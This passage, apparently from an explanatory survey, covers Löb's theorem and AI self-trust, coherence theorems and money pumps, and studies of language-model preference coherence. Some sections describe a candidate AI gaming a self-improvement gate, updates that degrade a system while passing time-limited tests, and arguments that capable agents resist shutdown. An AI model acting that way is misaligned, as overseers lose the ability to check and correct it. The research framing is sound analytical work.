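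*Logical Induction* proves that no program can calculate, for every theorem and every price below a dollar, such as 99 cents, how long to wait until the theorem's price stays above that level. Such a program could be used to decide whether any statement is provable. One would search for a proof of the statement and, at the same time, for a day on which its price was too low for a theorem, according to the program's calculations. One of the two searches would always succeed, which contradicts the fact that no program can decide provability in general.

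The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. To find each day's prices, it goes through possible price lists one by one and tests each against every way the statements could be true or false. With 30 statements, that means about a billion combinations for each price list. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also produces only beliefs and doesn't choose actions. *Embedded Agency* notes that the results on trusting a future self cover only limited kinds of decision-making, such as settling for any outcome above a threshold.

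### Löb's theorem with limited resources

Real machines can only search through proofs up to some maximum length. For any one limit, F can prove that its proofs of S up to that length are reliable, by checking every candidate and either finding a proof of S or confirming that there is none. This gets around Löb's theorem for a search with a fixed limit, but the dam's program would have to do the copy's whole search itself before building the copy.

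Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved that a version of Löb's theorem applies even to a general argument that would avoid this work by covering all limits at once. Let S(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*. Suppose F proves that, for every *k*, S(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *k* characters. Then F proves S(*k*) for every sufficiently large *k*. With an efficient proof checker, the result also holds when the length limit is any function that grows faster than the logarithm of *k*.

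Critch used the theorem to show that two programs can cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's code and looks for a proof, with at most *k* characters, that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

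FairBot can cooperate with a copy of itself, even though each program seems to be waiting for the other and one would expect both to give up and defect. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists tried the puzzle, and none at first gave the right answer for a valid reason. Let S(*k*) be the statement that FairBot, searching proofs of at most *k* characters, cooperates with its copy. If S(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes S(*k*) true. This implication can be proved in F from the program's code for every *k*, so by Critch's theorem F proves S(*k*) for every large enough *k*. With a large enough limit, both programs find a proof and cooperate.

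FairBot's own action makes the proved statement true, whereas a proof that setting 412 is safe has no effect on whether the dam holds. Löb's theorem therefore obstructs the kind of trust needed in the dam case but makes possible the kind FairBot needs. Both results still hold when proof length is limited.

### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Some machine-learning researchers have objected that the starting problem is artificial. People predict their own behaviour reasonably well without proving anything, so an AI could presumably do the same. Engineers also routinely prove useful facts about programs by writing ones that are easy to analyse, even though no method works for every program. An AI could likewise choose successors that are easy to check, or require a separate safety proof for each change.

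The second half of this objection is right about undecidability but does not fully apply to the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle concerns a very natural successor, one that reasons as its builder does and acts on its conclusions, rather than strange programs that nobody would write. Restricting successors to simpler designs avoids the problem but excludes that successor.

The comparison with people is stronger, since it shows that an agent can function without a proof of its own reliability. But people's predictions about themselves often fail, and an AI might change itself far more often than people do. If it made a billion changes, each would need a failure rate of about one in ten billion for a 90 per cent chance that none went wrong. It is an open question whether informal judgment could be that reliable.

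Christiano defended the research on other grounds. People act as if their decisions are good because their beliefs match reality, but nobody has a satisfactory formal account of that reasoning. An agent that relies on experience instead of proof avoids the obstacle, but it still needs an account of why it should trust itself. Logical induction gives a partial account, but only for an ideal reasoner with an enormous amount of time.

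The exemption claim is therefore correct about the obstacle itself. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies Löb's theorem to generative models and concludes that they cannot perform unrestricted self-verification, but it equates what a model can verify with what a formal theory can prove. An ordinary chatbot can assert that its successor will be reliable without proving it. The assertion is only as credible as the evidence for it, which has to come from elsewhere, usually from tests.

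*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies automatic tests, or gates, that decide whether an AI may replace itself with a modified version. It proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else. As in the halting problem proof, a candidate can run the gate on itself, then fail at its task if accepted and succeed if rejected. Random choices do not help either.

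A gate can avoid this trap by judging candidates only on what they do within a time limit. A candidate that has to run the whole gate first will run out of time. But the gate then measures a substitute for what its designers want. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that a perfect gate of this kind would accept, although every one makes the system worse. With ten tasks, it goes like this:

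| Version | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 9 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 7 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes the system faster at one task but unable to solve another that it used to solve slowly. This involves no self-reference and no attempt to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost tasks. It is unknown how fast such losses could grow if the system adapted to the testing schedule.

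## Coherence theorems and agents not built to maximise utility

The limits so far concern what a system can compute, learn, prove or trust. Decision theory adds limits on how an agent can choose without losing something it wants. The claim that neural and probabilistic systems are exempt seems especially natural here, because nobody builds a language model by writing down a utility function for it to maximise.

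### What the theorems state

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about choices between *lotteries*, which give each possible outcome a known probability. A certain outcome counts as a lottery too. The theorem has four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
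- **Continuity.** Suppose the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z. It then prefers a gamble between X and Z to a certain Y if the chance of X is high enough, and prefers Y if the chance of Z is high enough.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of X to a 30 per cent chance of Y when the other 70 per cent leads to the same result in both cases. The same holds for every other probability above zero.

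An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

For example, suppose someone likes a beach holiday best, then the mountains, then staying at home. We can assign the beach a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. By continuity, some gamble between the beach and home is exactly as good to this person as the mountains. If that gamble has a 70 per cent chance of the beach, the mountains have a utility of 0.7. By independence, a 60 per cent chance of the mountains, with home otherwise, is as good as a 42 per cent chance of the beach (0.6 × 0.7), with home otherwise. This person therefore prefers a 50 per cent chance of the beach to a 60 per cent chance of the mountains.

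The axioms are about patterns of choice, so an agent is not exempt from them just because it is a neural network. But the theorem does not show that any particular agent satisfies them, or that an agent loses anything by violating them.

The *Dutch book theorem* does involve a loss, but it is about beliefs. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 60 per cent to rain tomorrow and 60 per cent to no rain. It considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one pays, so the agent loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If its two probabilities were 40 per cent each, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from the agent instead, for 80 cents, and collect $1. An agent can be made to lose in this way if and only if its probabilities break the rules of probability theory. A companion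 theorem extends this result to agents that revise their probabilities in any way other than conditionalisation, the standard method. Both theorems assume that the agent accepts every bet it considers fair, but an agent that added up its bets first could refuse the second ticket.

The statistician Abraham Wald's *complete class theorem*, from the 1940s, is about policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. Under standard conditions, an agent's policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every circumstance a probability above zero.

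### A money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with A and $100.

| Trade | What the agent has afterwards |
|---|---|
| A and $1 for C | C and $99 |
| C and $1 for B | B and $98 |
| B and $1 for A | A and $97 |

After three trades, the agent has A again and is $3 poorer. If the offers continue, 33 rounds leave it with A and $1.

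An agent that knows all three offers in advance can avoid this loss. It can predict that it would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave it with A and $97. It prefers C and $99, so it stops after the first trade.

Foresight is not a general defence, however. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a pump that works on agents who look ahead. Suppose the agent has A and knows that it will get up to three offers, and that accepting one ends the series:

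1. pay $1 to keep A;
2. swap A for B;
3. swap A for C.

If the agent reached the third offer, it would accept, because it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with C. It prefers B to C, so it would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave it with B. The agent would rather have A and $99 than B and $100, so it accepts the first offer and pays $1 to keep A. If it had refused all three offers, it would have kept both A and the full $100.

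### The argument about capable agents

Money pumps are part of a well-known argument about advanced AI, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro put forward in 2007 and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed. It uses the idea of a *dominated strategy*, one that leaves the agent worse off than another available strategy in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Paying $1 for something one could have kept for free is an example. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

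1. Any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in some situations.
2. Sufficiently capable AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore sufficiently capable AI agents can be represented as maximising expected utility.

People often add that such agents will seek power or resist being switched off, which requires further premises.

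The second premise has some initial plausibility, and Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the case for it. Developers put enormous effort into making AI systems competent, keep the versions that do well, and increasingly use AI to improve AI. Wasting resources looks like a form of incompetence, so we would expect this process to remove it.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that are supposed to imply the first premise and found that none of them does.

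| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Satisfying the axioms is equivalent to maximising expected utility | Any link between breaking an axiom and a dominated strategy |
| Dutch book | Incoherent probabilities allow a certain loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Complete class | An undominated policy maximises expected utility | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

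Money-pump arguments could supply the missing link by supporting the axioms one at a time. Gustafsson gives such arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity there is only something close to a money-pump argument. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to avoid any risk of some disaster, whether the risk is 10 per cent or one in a billion. Bales points out that the agent's choice may be strange, but the agent has not suffered a certain loss, because the penny reduced the risk.

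Thornley focuses on completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume that preferences are complete, so they fail if the argument for completeness fails.

### An agent with incomplete preferences

An agent may lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has a *preferential gap*. If it is indifferent, any small improvement to one option will make it prefer that option. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, for example, will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. If it has a preferential gap, it may still lack a preference after a small improvement. In Thornley's example, a person who cannot rank a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them if the egg comes with an extra dollar.

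No utility function describes this person's preferences. If the egg and the album had the same utility, the egg with a dollar would have to be better than the album. Having to choose something doesn't change this, because an arbitrary choice reveals no preference.

A gap seems to expose the agent to a different money pump. Suppose it has the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. It has no preference at either step, so it might accept both swaps and end up a dollar poorer.

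Thornley's remedy is a rule: never choose an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. The agent's possible paths are then as follows:

| First choice | Second choice | Result | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the egg | None | Egg | Yes |
| Take the album | Keep the album | Album | Yes |
| Take the album | Swap it back for a fee | Egg minus $1 | No, because the agent turned down the egg |

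The rule doesn't make the agent act against its preferences here, because the agent does not prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album. Thornley proves that this holds in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent turns down X for a choice between Y and Z only if at least one of them is no worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires Z. This would go against the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X by transitivity, and the agent would not have turned down X for two worse options.

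An agent with cyclic preferences could follow the same rule only by acting against its preferences. In the three-trade pump, it would have to refuse the last swap even though it wants to make it, because it has already turned down A without a fee. So the rule removes the penalty for gaps in preferences but doesn't make cycles harmless.

The rule needed a correction for uncertainty. Suppose the agent gives up the egg for a lottery ticket it prefers, and the ticket loses. Someone then offers it the egg for a dollar. The original rule forbids the purchase, since the egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg it turned down, so the agent is left with a worthless ticket. After a commenter raised a case like this, Thornley restricted the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since turning the option down.

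Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved a more general result that covers uncertainty. Petersen's agent compares whole plans. At each point it chooses among the plans acceptable to it, excluding any that were worse than another such plan at an earlier point. An agent that follows this rule never accepts a certain loss or passes up a certain gain. Petersen adapted the rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rationality does not require preferences to be complete or even transitive, only that no cycle of preferences includes a strict preference.

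The first premise of the argument is therefore false as it stands. An agent can avoid every dominated strategy without maximising expected utility, as long as it remembers what it has turned down. This supports part of the exemption claim, but not the part about neural networks, because a short hand-written program could follow the rule too.

Gustafsson would object to the rule because he assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent still has, so the egg it gave up earlier should make no difference. This principle of rationality has some appeal, but the argument about AI is a prediction about how agents will behave. Thornley replies that a capable agent has a good reason to take its past into account, since doing so protects it from loss.

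It is also unsettled how an agent with gaps in its preferences should choose between gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes contains the egg and which the album, and the left box also contains a dollar. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes, so it seems free to take either. Yet each box is equally likely to contain the egg or the album, and only the left adds a dollar, so the right looks plainly worse. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that rationality requires taking the left box.

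### Whether the theorems still matter

Several readers objected to Thornley's title, and one compared it to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Some voting methods fall outside Arrow's assumptions, but nobody concludes that his theorem doesn't exist. On this view, a coherence theorem is any theorem that connects sensible principles of choice with some property of the agent, and many such theorems exist.

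Thornley accepts that people may use the term this way, but replies that theorems of this kind do not establish the first premise. He is right about the logic. The objection still has some force, because the theorems show which principle an agent must break if it does not maximise expected utility. An agent that has complete preferences and satisfies the other three axioms must maximise expected utility.

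Another objection is that the agent will appear to observers to have complete preferences. After choosing the egg over the album, it will never accept the album minus a dollar for the egg, and the rule excludes more options with every choice. Thornley replies that many options remain open. For example, the agent may still have no preference between the egg and the album plus a dollar. After a wide enough variety of choices, it would behave as if its preferences were complete, but this might take a very long time or never happen.

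Petersen adds that following a plan does not reveal a preference. A mule that cannot rank hay and water may pick the hay at random and set off towards it. An observer can then predict where the mule will end up, but this does not mean it preferred hay. Petersen also puts a limit on the effect when unexpected options appear. Suppose the options fall into groups, such as versions of the egg and versions of the album, and the agent can rank options within a group but not across groups. The choice then remains arbitrary between at least as many options as there are groups, here the best egg and the best album.

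The AI safety researcher John Wentworth replied to Petersen that this only moves the problem to the start, because the agent picks a plan arbitrarily and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Wentworth's point seems right for predicting what an agent will do once it has chosen a plan. But using a utility function to predict which plan it will choose would wrongly imply that the agent prefers one of them.

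### Committees and markets

Wentworth had earlier proposed a way to describe agents with gaps. In *Why Subagents?*, he imagines an agent that likes any topping better than plain cheese pizza and likes pepperoni and mushroom together best. If it has only one of the two toppings, it will not swap it for the other. It behaves like a committee of two, each with its own utility function:

| Pizza | Utility for the pepperoni lover | Utility for the mushroom lover |
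|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

The committee accepts a swap only if it raises at least one member's utility and lowers nobody's. It will therefore trade cheese for pepperoni, and pepperoni for both toppings, but never pepperoni for mushroom. Wentworth explains that a large enough committee can represent any consistent preferences over a finite number of options. So an agent without a single utility function can still be a collection of utility maximisers, at least for choices without uncertainty, the only kind his post covers.

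He regards financial markets as a real example. Traders accept only deals that suit them, so a market is hard to exploit, but it has no utility function of its own. Its behaviour depends on who owns what. Suppose a market contains 60,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, and an outsider offers 50,000 peppers for 10,000 of the mushrooms. The market may accept if nearly everything belongs to Alice, who mainly wants peppers, but refuse if it belongs to Bob, who mainly wants mushrooms.

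A committee with vetoes cannot be pumped, but it can pass up a certain gain. Suppose it has the egg and could swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. It refuses the first swap because the album is not an improvement on the egg, so it never gets the dollar.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* that capable agents would not let this happen. Suppose a market gets two offers. The first takes one pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, and the second gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Each offer harms one of them, so a market with vetoes refuses both. But if they accept both, Alice gains two peppers and Bob loses nothing, and Alice can then give Bob one of the peppers so that both gain. Soares expects clever traders to find such deals and,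 as a result, to behave more and more like a single agent as a group. Even if they couldn't trade afterwards, they could agree in advance. If a coin toss will decide which of them gains a million dollars while the other loses one dollar, both are better off agreeing to accept either result.

In the dialogue, Wentworth concedes much of this but maintains that many real systems, including markets and bacteria, resist money-pumping yet pass up certain gains. The two positions are compatible, because Soares's argument is about very capable agents that can make deals and agree on what is fair.

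It is less clear that the same pressure would remove the gaps in an agent that follows Petersen's rule. Such an agent compares whole plans, so it would not refuse both of the market's offers when accepting both is better. It can take guaranteed gains without a complete ranking of its options.

Other pressures may close the gaps in an AI's preferences. One of Thornley's readers expected an advanced AI to think harder whenever the stakes were high, until it had worked out whether it valued the egg or the album more. Another gave reasons why gaps might persist. Complete preferences might take too much computation, or an AI might copy human preferences that have gaps of their own, or learn to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. Neither side has a theorem that settles the question, so the answer depends on how people train AI systems and what those systems learn.

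### The price of consistency

The argument's second premise, that capable agents will avoid dominated strategies, also has problems. An agent loses money through inconsistent preferences only if someone knows about them, wants to exploit them and can make the right offers. Bales also notes that swindlers rarely exploit inconsistent preferences. They lie, threaten or use better information, and an agent with perfectly consistent preferences is no safer from these tactics.

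Successful organisations are often inconsistent. Suppose the three members of a company's board rank three plans as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Many companies in competitive markets still make decisions by majority vote, presumably because such cycles are rarely exploited or because voting has other advantages.

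Consistency also takes computation. Suppose an agent describes the world with 60 yes-or-no facts, which allow about 10<sup>18</sup> states. Calculating one option's expected utility by going through every state, at a billion states per second, would take more than 36 years. An agent that only behaves as if it had done the calculation must still produce the same answers, so a lack of explicit utilities does not remove the difficulty. Coarser descriptions and approximations reduce the work, but the agent's choices may no longer be fully consistent.

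An agent may therefore do better by tolerating some losses. If checking a decision for consistency costs ten cents of computing time, and one unchecked decision in a thousand leads to a loss of $20, checking costs five times as much as the losses it prevents. Checking might become worthwhile if an opponent could find the inconsistency and exploit it thousands of times.

Even an AI that designs its own successor may have a reason to leave inconsistencies in the successor's preferences. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. It might, for example, use resources to get A instead of C, which the original AI would consider a waste.

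Bales concludes that the strong version of the argument fails but a weaker version holds. Pressure to be competent will probably push AI systems towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often face or in which others could easily exploit them. The weaker version gives no reason to think that they will fully become expected utility maximisers.

### Whether every agent maximises some utility function

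A different objection is that the argument's conclusion is true but empty. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences seem cyclic, but Bales shows that the agent can also be described as preferring a banana now to an apple now, a carrot in one minute to a banana in one minute, and an apple in two minutes to a carrot in two minutes. These preferences concern six different outcomes and contain no cycle.

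Any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility by assigning a utility of 1 to doing exactly what the agent does and 0 to everything else. Under this assignment, even a robot that only twitches maximises its expected utility.

If outcomes can be described in as much detail as one likes, a language model trivially maximises expected utility, so nobody can argue that it escapes the formal limits because it isn't a utility maximiser. But then we can't use that fact to predict anything about what the model will do.

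Predicting an agent's behaviour requires deciding which differences between outcomes count. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He argues that having A after paying a dollar and having A after paying a dollar "when-you-could-have-kept-A" are the same, so an agent cannot escape the money pump by distinguishing them. For an AI, Bales suggests using knowledge of how developers train such systems, or assuming that their utility functions are fairly simple. Either way, the prediction depends on claims about the system that no theorem provides.

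Even a meaningful utility function need not be about the state of the world. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) describes a trading program that copies what a pure profit maximiser would do whenever that is legal, and otherwise makes no trade. Its utility is 1 if it follows this rule and 0 if it doesn't, so it maximises expected utility without breaking the law to make money. The post argues that the real disagreement is about which agents are easier to train, more useful and more likely to be deployed.

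A test of whether a real system is coherent must therefore specify in advance what counts as the same outcome. Suppose a model prefers A to B when the question lists A first, but B to A when it lists B first. A researcher can call this inconsistent only by assuming that the model has no preferences about the order of the options.

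## How coherent trained language models are

Researchers can give a language model thousands of choices and check whether its answers are consistent with one another. Each test covers only certain kinds of choice, and a model that passes one may fail another.

### One ranking behind many choices

In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and ten colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for a single utility scale behind the answers. They used a statistical model based on the work of the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which gives each outcome a utility plus random variation. The bigger the difference between two utilities, the more often a language model should choose the outcome with the higher one. If the difference equals one standard deviation of the combined variation, it should choose that outcome 84 per cent of the time. According to Andrews, the result shows that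 larger models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility but sometimes have unappealing goals.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes came from four domains: saving the lives of people of different religions, saving the lives of people from different countries, saving the lives of animals of different species, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of 94.4 per cent. The lowest accuracy for any model and domain was 88.9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

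This tests whether a model's choices follow one stable ranking, which requires transitivity. It does not test the independence axiom, which is about gambles. Some choices were probably easy to predict, because outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas contain a number, and the rule "save more lives" would account for many answers. But accuracy was still 92.1 per cent for the policies, which contained no such numbers.

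In this format, a utility function that nobody wrote into the models predicts most of their choices, so the lack of a written goal cannot support the claim that they are exempt from the formal limits.

### Whether the preferences work as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman's main objection to such studies is that choosing between two described outcomes is very unlike the situations in which a misbehaving AI would do harm. A model might rank outcomes consistently without acting to bring about the ones it ranks highly.

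To find out, they gave the same seven models four writing tasks: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. One version of each task offered an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which text in each of the 8,400 pairs was better, without seeing what the sponsor had offered.

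If the preferences motivated the models, the texts written for high-ranked outcomes should have won clearly more than half the time. They won 51.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often the first version's text won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
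| Plea to make a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The models could therefore write better or worse, and the judges could tell the difference. Larger gaps in utility had no effect either, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not improve the texts. Letting the models reason before writing also did not help.

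One possible explanation is that the models did not believe the offer, since sponsors do not normally save 1,000 lives in return for a good essay. The effect of harmful outcomes shows that the models gave some weight to the consequences in the prompt, but training to avoid harmful requests could produce that effect on its own. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most capable models because of cost.

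An agent that maximised expected utility would write a better essay if it wanted the outcome on offer, believed the offer and was able to write one. This result therefore supports a limited form of the exemption claim. A utility function that fits a model's choices between pairs of outcomes may not predict what the model does elsewhere. Arguments that an AI will resist correction to protect its goals assume that its preferences guide its actions, and a consistent ranking of outcomes alone is not evidence that they do.

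### Preferences in a single token

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied the choices that models make without written reasoning. They offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk, and required a one-letter reply. For seven of the models, they could read the scores that the network gives to the possible letters before one is sampled. The rule that turns these scores into probabilities has the same form as a standard economic model of choice, in which people pick the option whose utility plus random noise is highest, so the scores can serve as utilities. For the other five models, they estimated the probabilities, mostly from repeated answers.

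They then ran six tests, on which a perfectly coherent model would score 1:

| What a coherent model does | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|
| Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Changes its preference gradually as a portfolio changes | 1.000 for all |
| Ranks three portfolios without a cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Replies with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
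| Gives two identical portfolios the same probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one appears | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The last two tests have nothing to do with investment. A score near 0 for identical portfolios means that the model almost always picks the same letter. Even the best score, 0.836, corresponds to an average split of about 58 to 42. In the last test, a score of 0.5 means that the odds changed by a factor of three, for example from 2:1 to 6:1. The model can still rank the two portfolios in the same order, so this failure is milder than it may seem. The test is called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is different from the independence axiom of expected utility.

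The high transitivity scores depend on a correction. Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and removed the effect of position before testing for cycles. Suppose the score for letter A is 3 points higher than the score for B when A is a low-risk portfolio, and 1 point higher when the two portfolios swap letters. Half the difference, 1 point, is a preference for the low-risk portfolio, and the remaining 2 points are a preference for the letter A. The correction keeps only the preference for the low-risk portfolio. Without it, the model would choose A with a probability of 95 per cent in one order and 73 per cent in the other, so it would usually buy whichever portfolio came first.

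Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias does no harm when the portfolios are identical, and that it appears only when the options are nearly equal in value. That is right for a single choice, but if someone else writes the list of options, they can use the order to steer every close decision in their own favour.

The models also had stable attitudes to risk. Buchanan and Foster describe each model's utility for a portfolio as *m* − *β*(*s*² + *m*²), where *m* is the expected return in per cent, *s* is the standard deviation and *β* measures the dislike of risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, but *β* ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114. At the lowest *β*, a portfolio with a return of 10 and a standard deviation of 30 has a higher utility (6.9) than one with a return of 6 and a standard deviation of 15 (5.2). At the highest *β*, the second portfolio has the higher utility (3.0, against −1.4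 for the first). Two people who give the same vague instruction to different models may therefore end up with different investments.

So these networks respond to the content of the options much as the agents of economic theory do, but unlike those agents, they are also swayed by the layout. The exemption claim is right about the layout, but this exemption only gives the models a weakness that other people can exploit.

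### Reasoning before choosing

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) measured how often language models' decisions satisfied the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models that wrote out their reasoning first satisfied the axioms consistently more often than models that answered at once, across several model families and sizes.

A closer test of one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, offered it choices such as $5 for certain or a 10 per cent chance of $100. The gamble is worth $10 on average. The model switched from the certain sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average value exceeded that sum, and it treated a stated probability of 30 per cent as 30 per cent. People typically overweight small probabilities and dislike losses more than they like equal gains.

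The model was less neutral about unknown probabilities. It nearly always chose a gamble with a known 50 per cent chance of winning over one with an unknown chance. This breaks no axiom if its estimate of the unknown chance is below 50 per cent. But if it also avoided the unknown gamble when the winning and losing results were swapped, no consistent set of probabilities could explain its choices.

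A short addition to the prompt could change the model's preferences completely. When Tak and colleagues told the model to show fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds, but its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. The same weights can therefore produce several fairly coherent sets of preferences, and no single utility function describes them all unless the wording of the prompt counts as part of the outcome.

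There is also a simple explanation for the effect of reasoning. A model that has room to write out its working can calculate the expected value of each gamble and choose the larger, which makes its choices between sums of money coherent. This doesn't help it choose between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, because there is no formula to apply.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

A chatbot that estimates a patient's chance of heart disease at 30 per cent may or may not use that figure when it recommends what to do. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that chatbots do not use their own estimates. They gave DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning four diagnosis tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. In one conversation, a model gave the probability that a patient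 had the condition. In another, given the same evidence, it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

The researchers did not need to know how heavily the model weighted a missed diagnosis, because whatever a rational agent's utilities, its decision depends on the patient's true condition only through its belief about that condition. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent probability of having a condition, and 30 of them have it. If the model diagnoses the condition in 20 of those 30 but in only 10 of the 70 healthy patients, its decisions use information that the 30 per cent figure does not reflect, so that figure cannot be the belief behind them.

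All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, many of them only slightly. Yamin and colleagues measured how much better they could predict a model's decision if they knew the patient's true condition as well as the stated probability. The improvement ranged from nothing to about 23 per cent. In 12 of the 16 cases, some improvement remained after they also accounted for the patient's recorded symptoms and other details.

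Random variation may explain part of the mismatch. When a model answered the same question several times, its stated probabilities typically differed by about 10 percentage points. The test would also detect a mismatch if the model based its decisions on a sound belief but reported that belief inaccurately. The result therefore rules out the stated probability as the belief behind the decisions, but it does not show that the decisions are irrational.

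The models did better when Yamin and colleagues checked whether a higher stated probability made a positive diagnosis more likely than a negative one. This held in nearly every case, and most of the exceptions involved the option to defer. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no significant violations.

Another test used only the models' stated probabilities. Suppose half the patients are over 50, and a model gives a 40 per cent chance of disease to those over 50 and 10 per cent to the rest. When it does not know a patient's age, it should give 25 per cent. The language models usually missed such averages by much more than a conventional statistical model did. The language models whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities were not consistently better on this test. A model can therefore be coherent in one respect and not in another, which a single score for "rationality" would hide.

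The exemption claim is correct that these models do not meet the standard of a rational agent, but this puts the user at a disadvantage. For example, a hospital might combine a model's probability with its own judgment of how bad a missed diagnosis is. The hospital would then lose some of the information that the model used to make its recommendation.

### Bets and trades against a language model

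The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that such incoherence follows from picking a model's replies according to their probabilities. Goldstein's example concerns two events, A and B, that cannot both happen. The model spreads its probability over three sets of answers, each of which is coherent:

| Probability of this set | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
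|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

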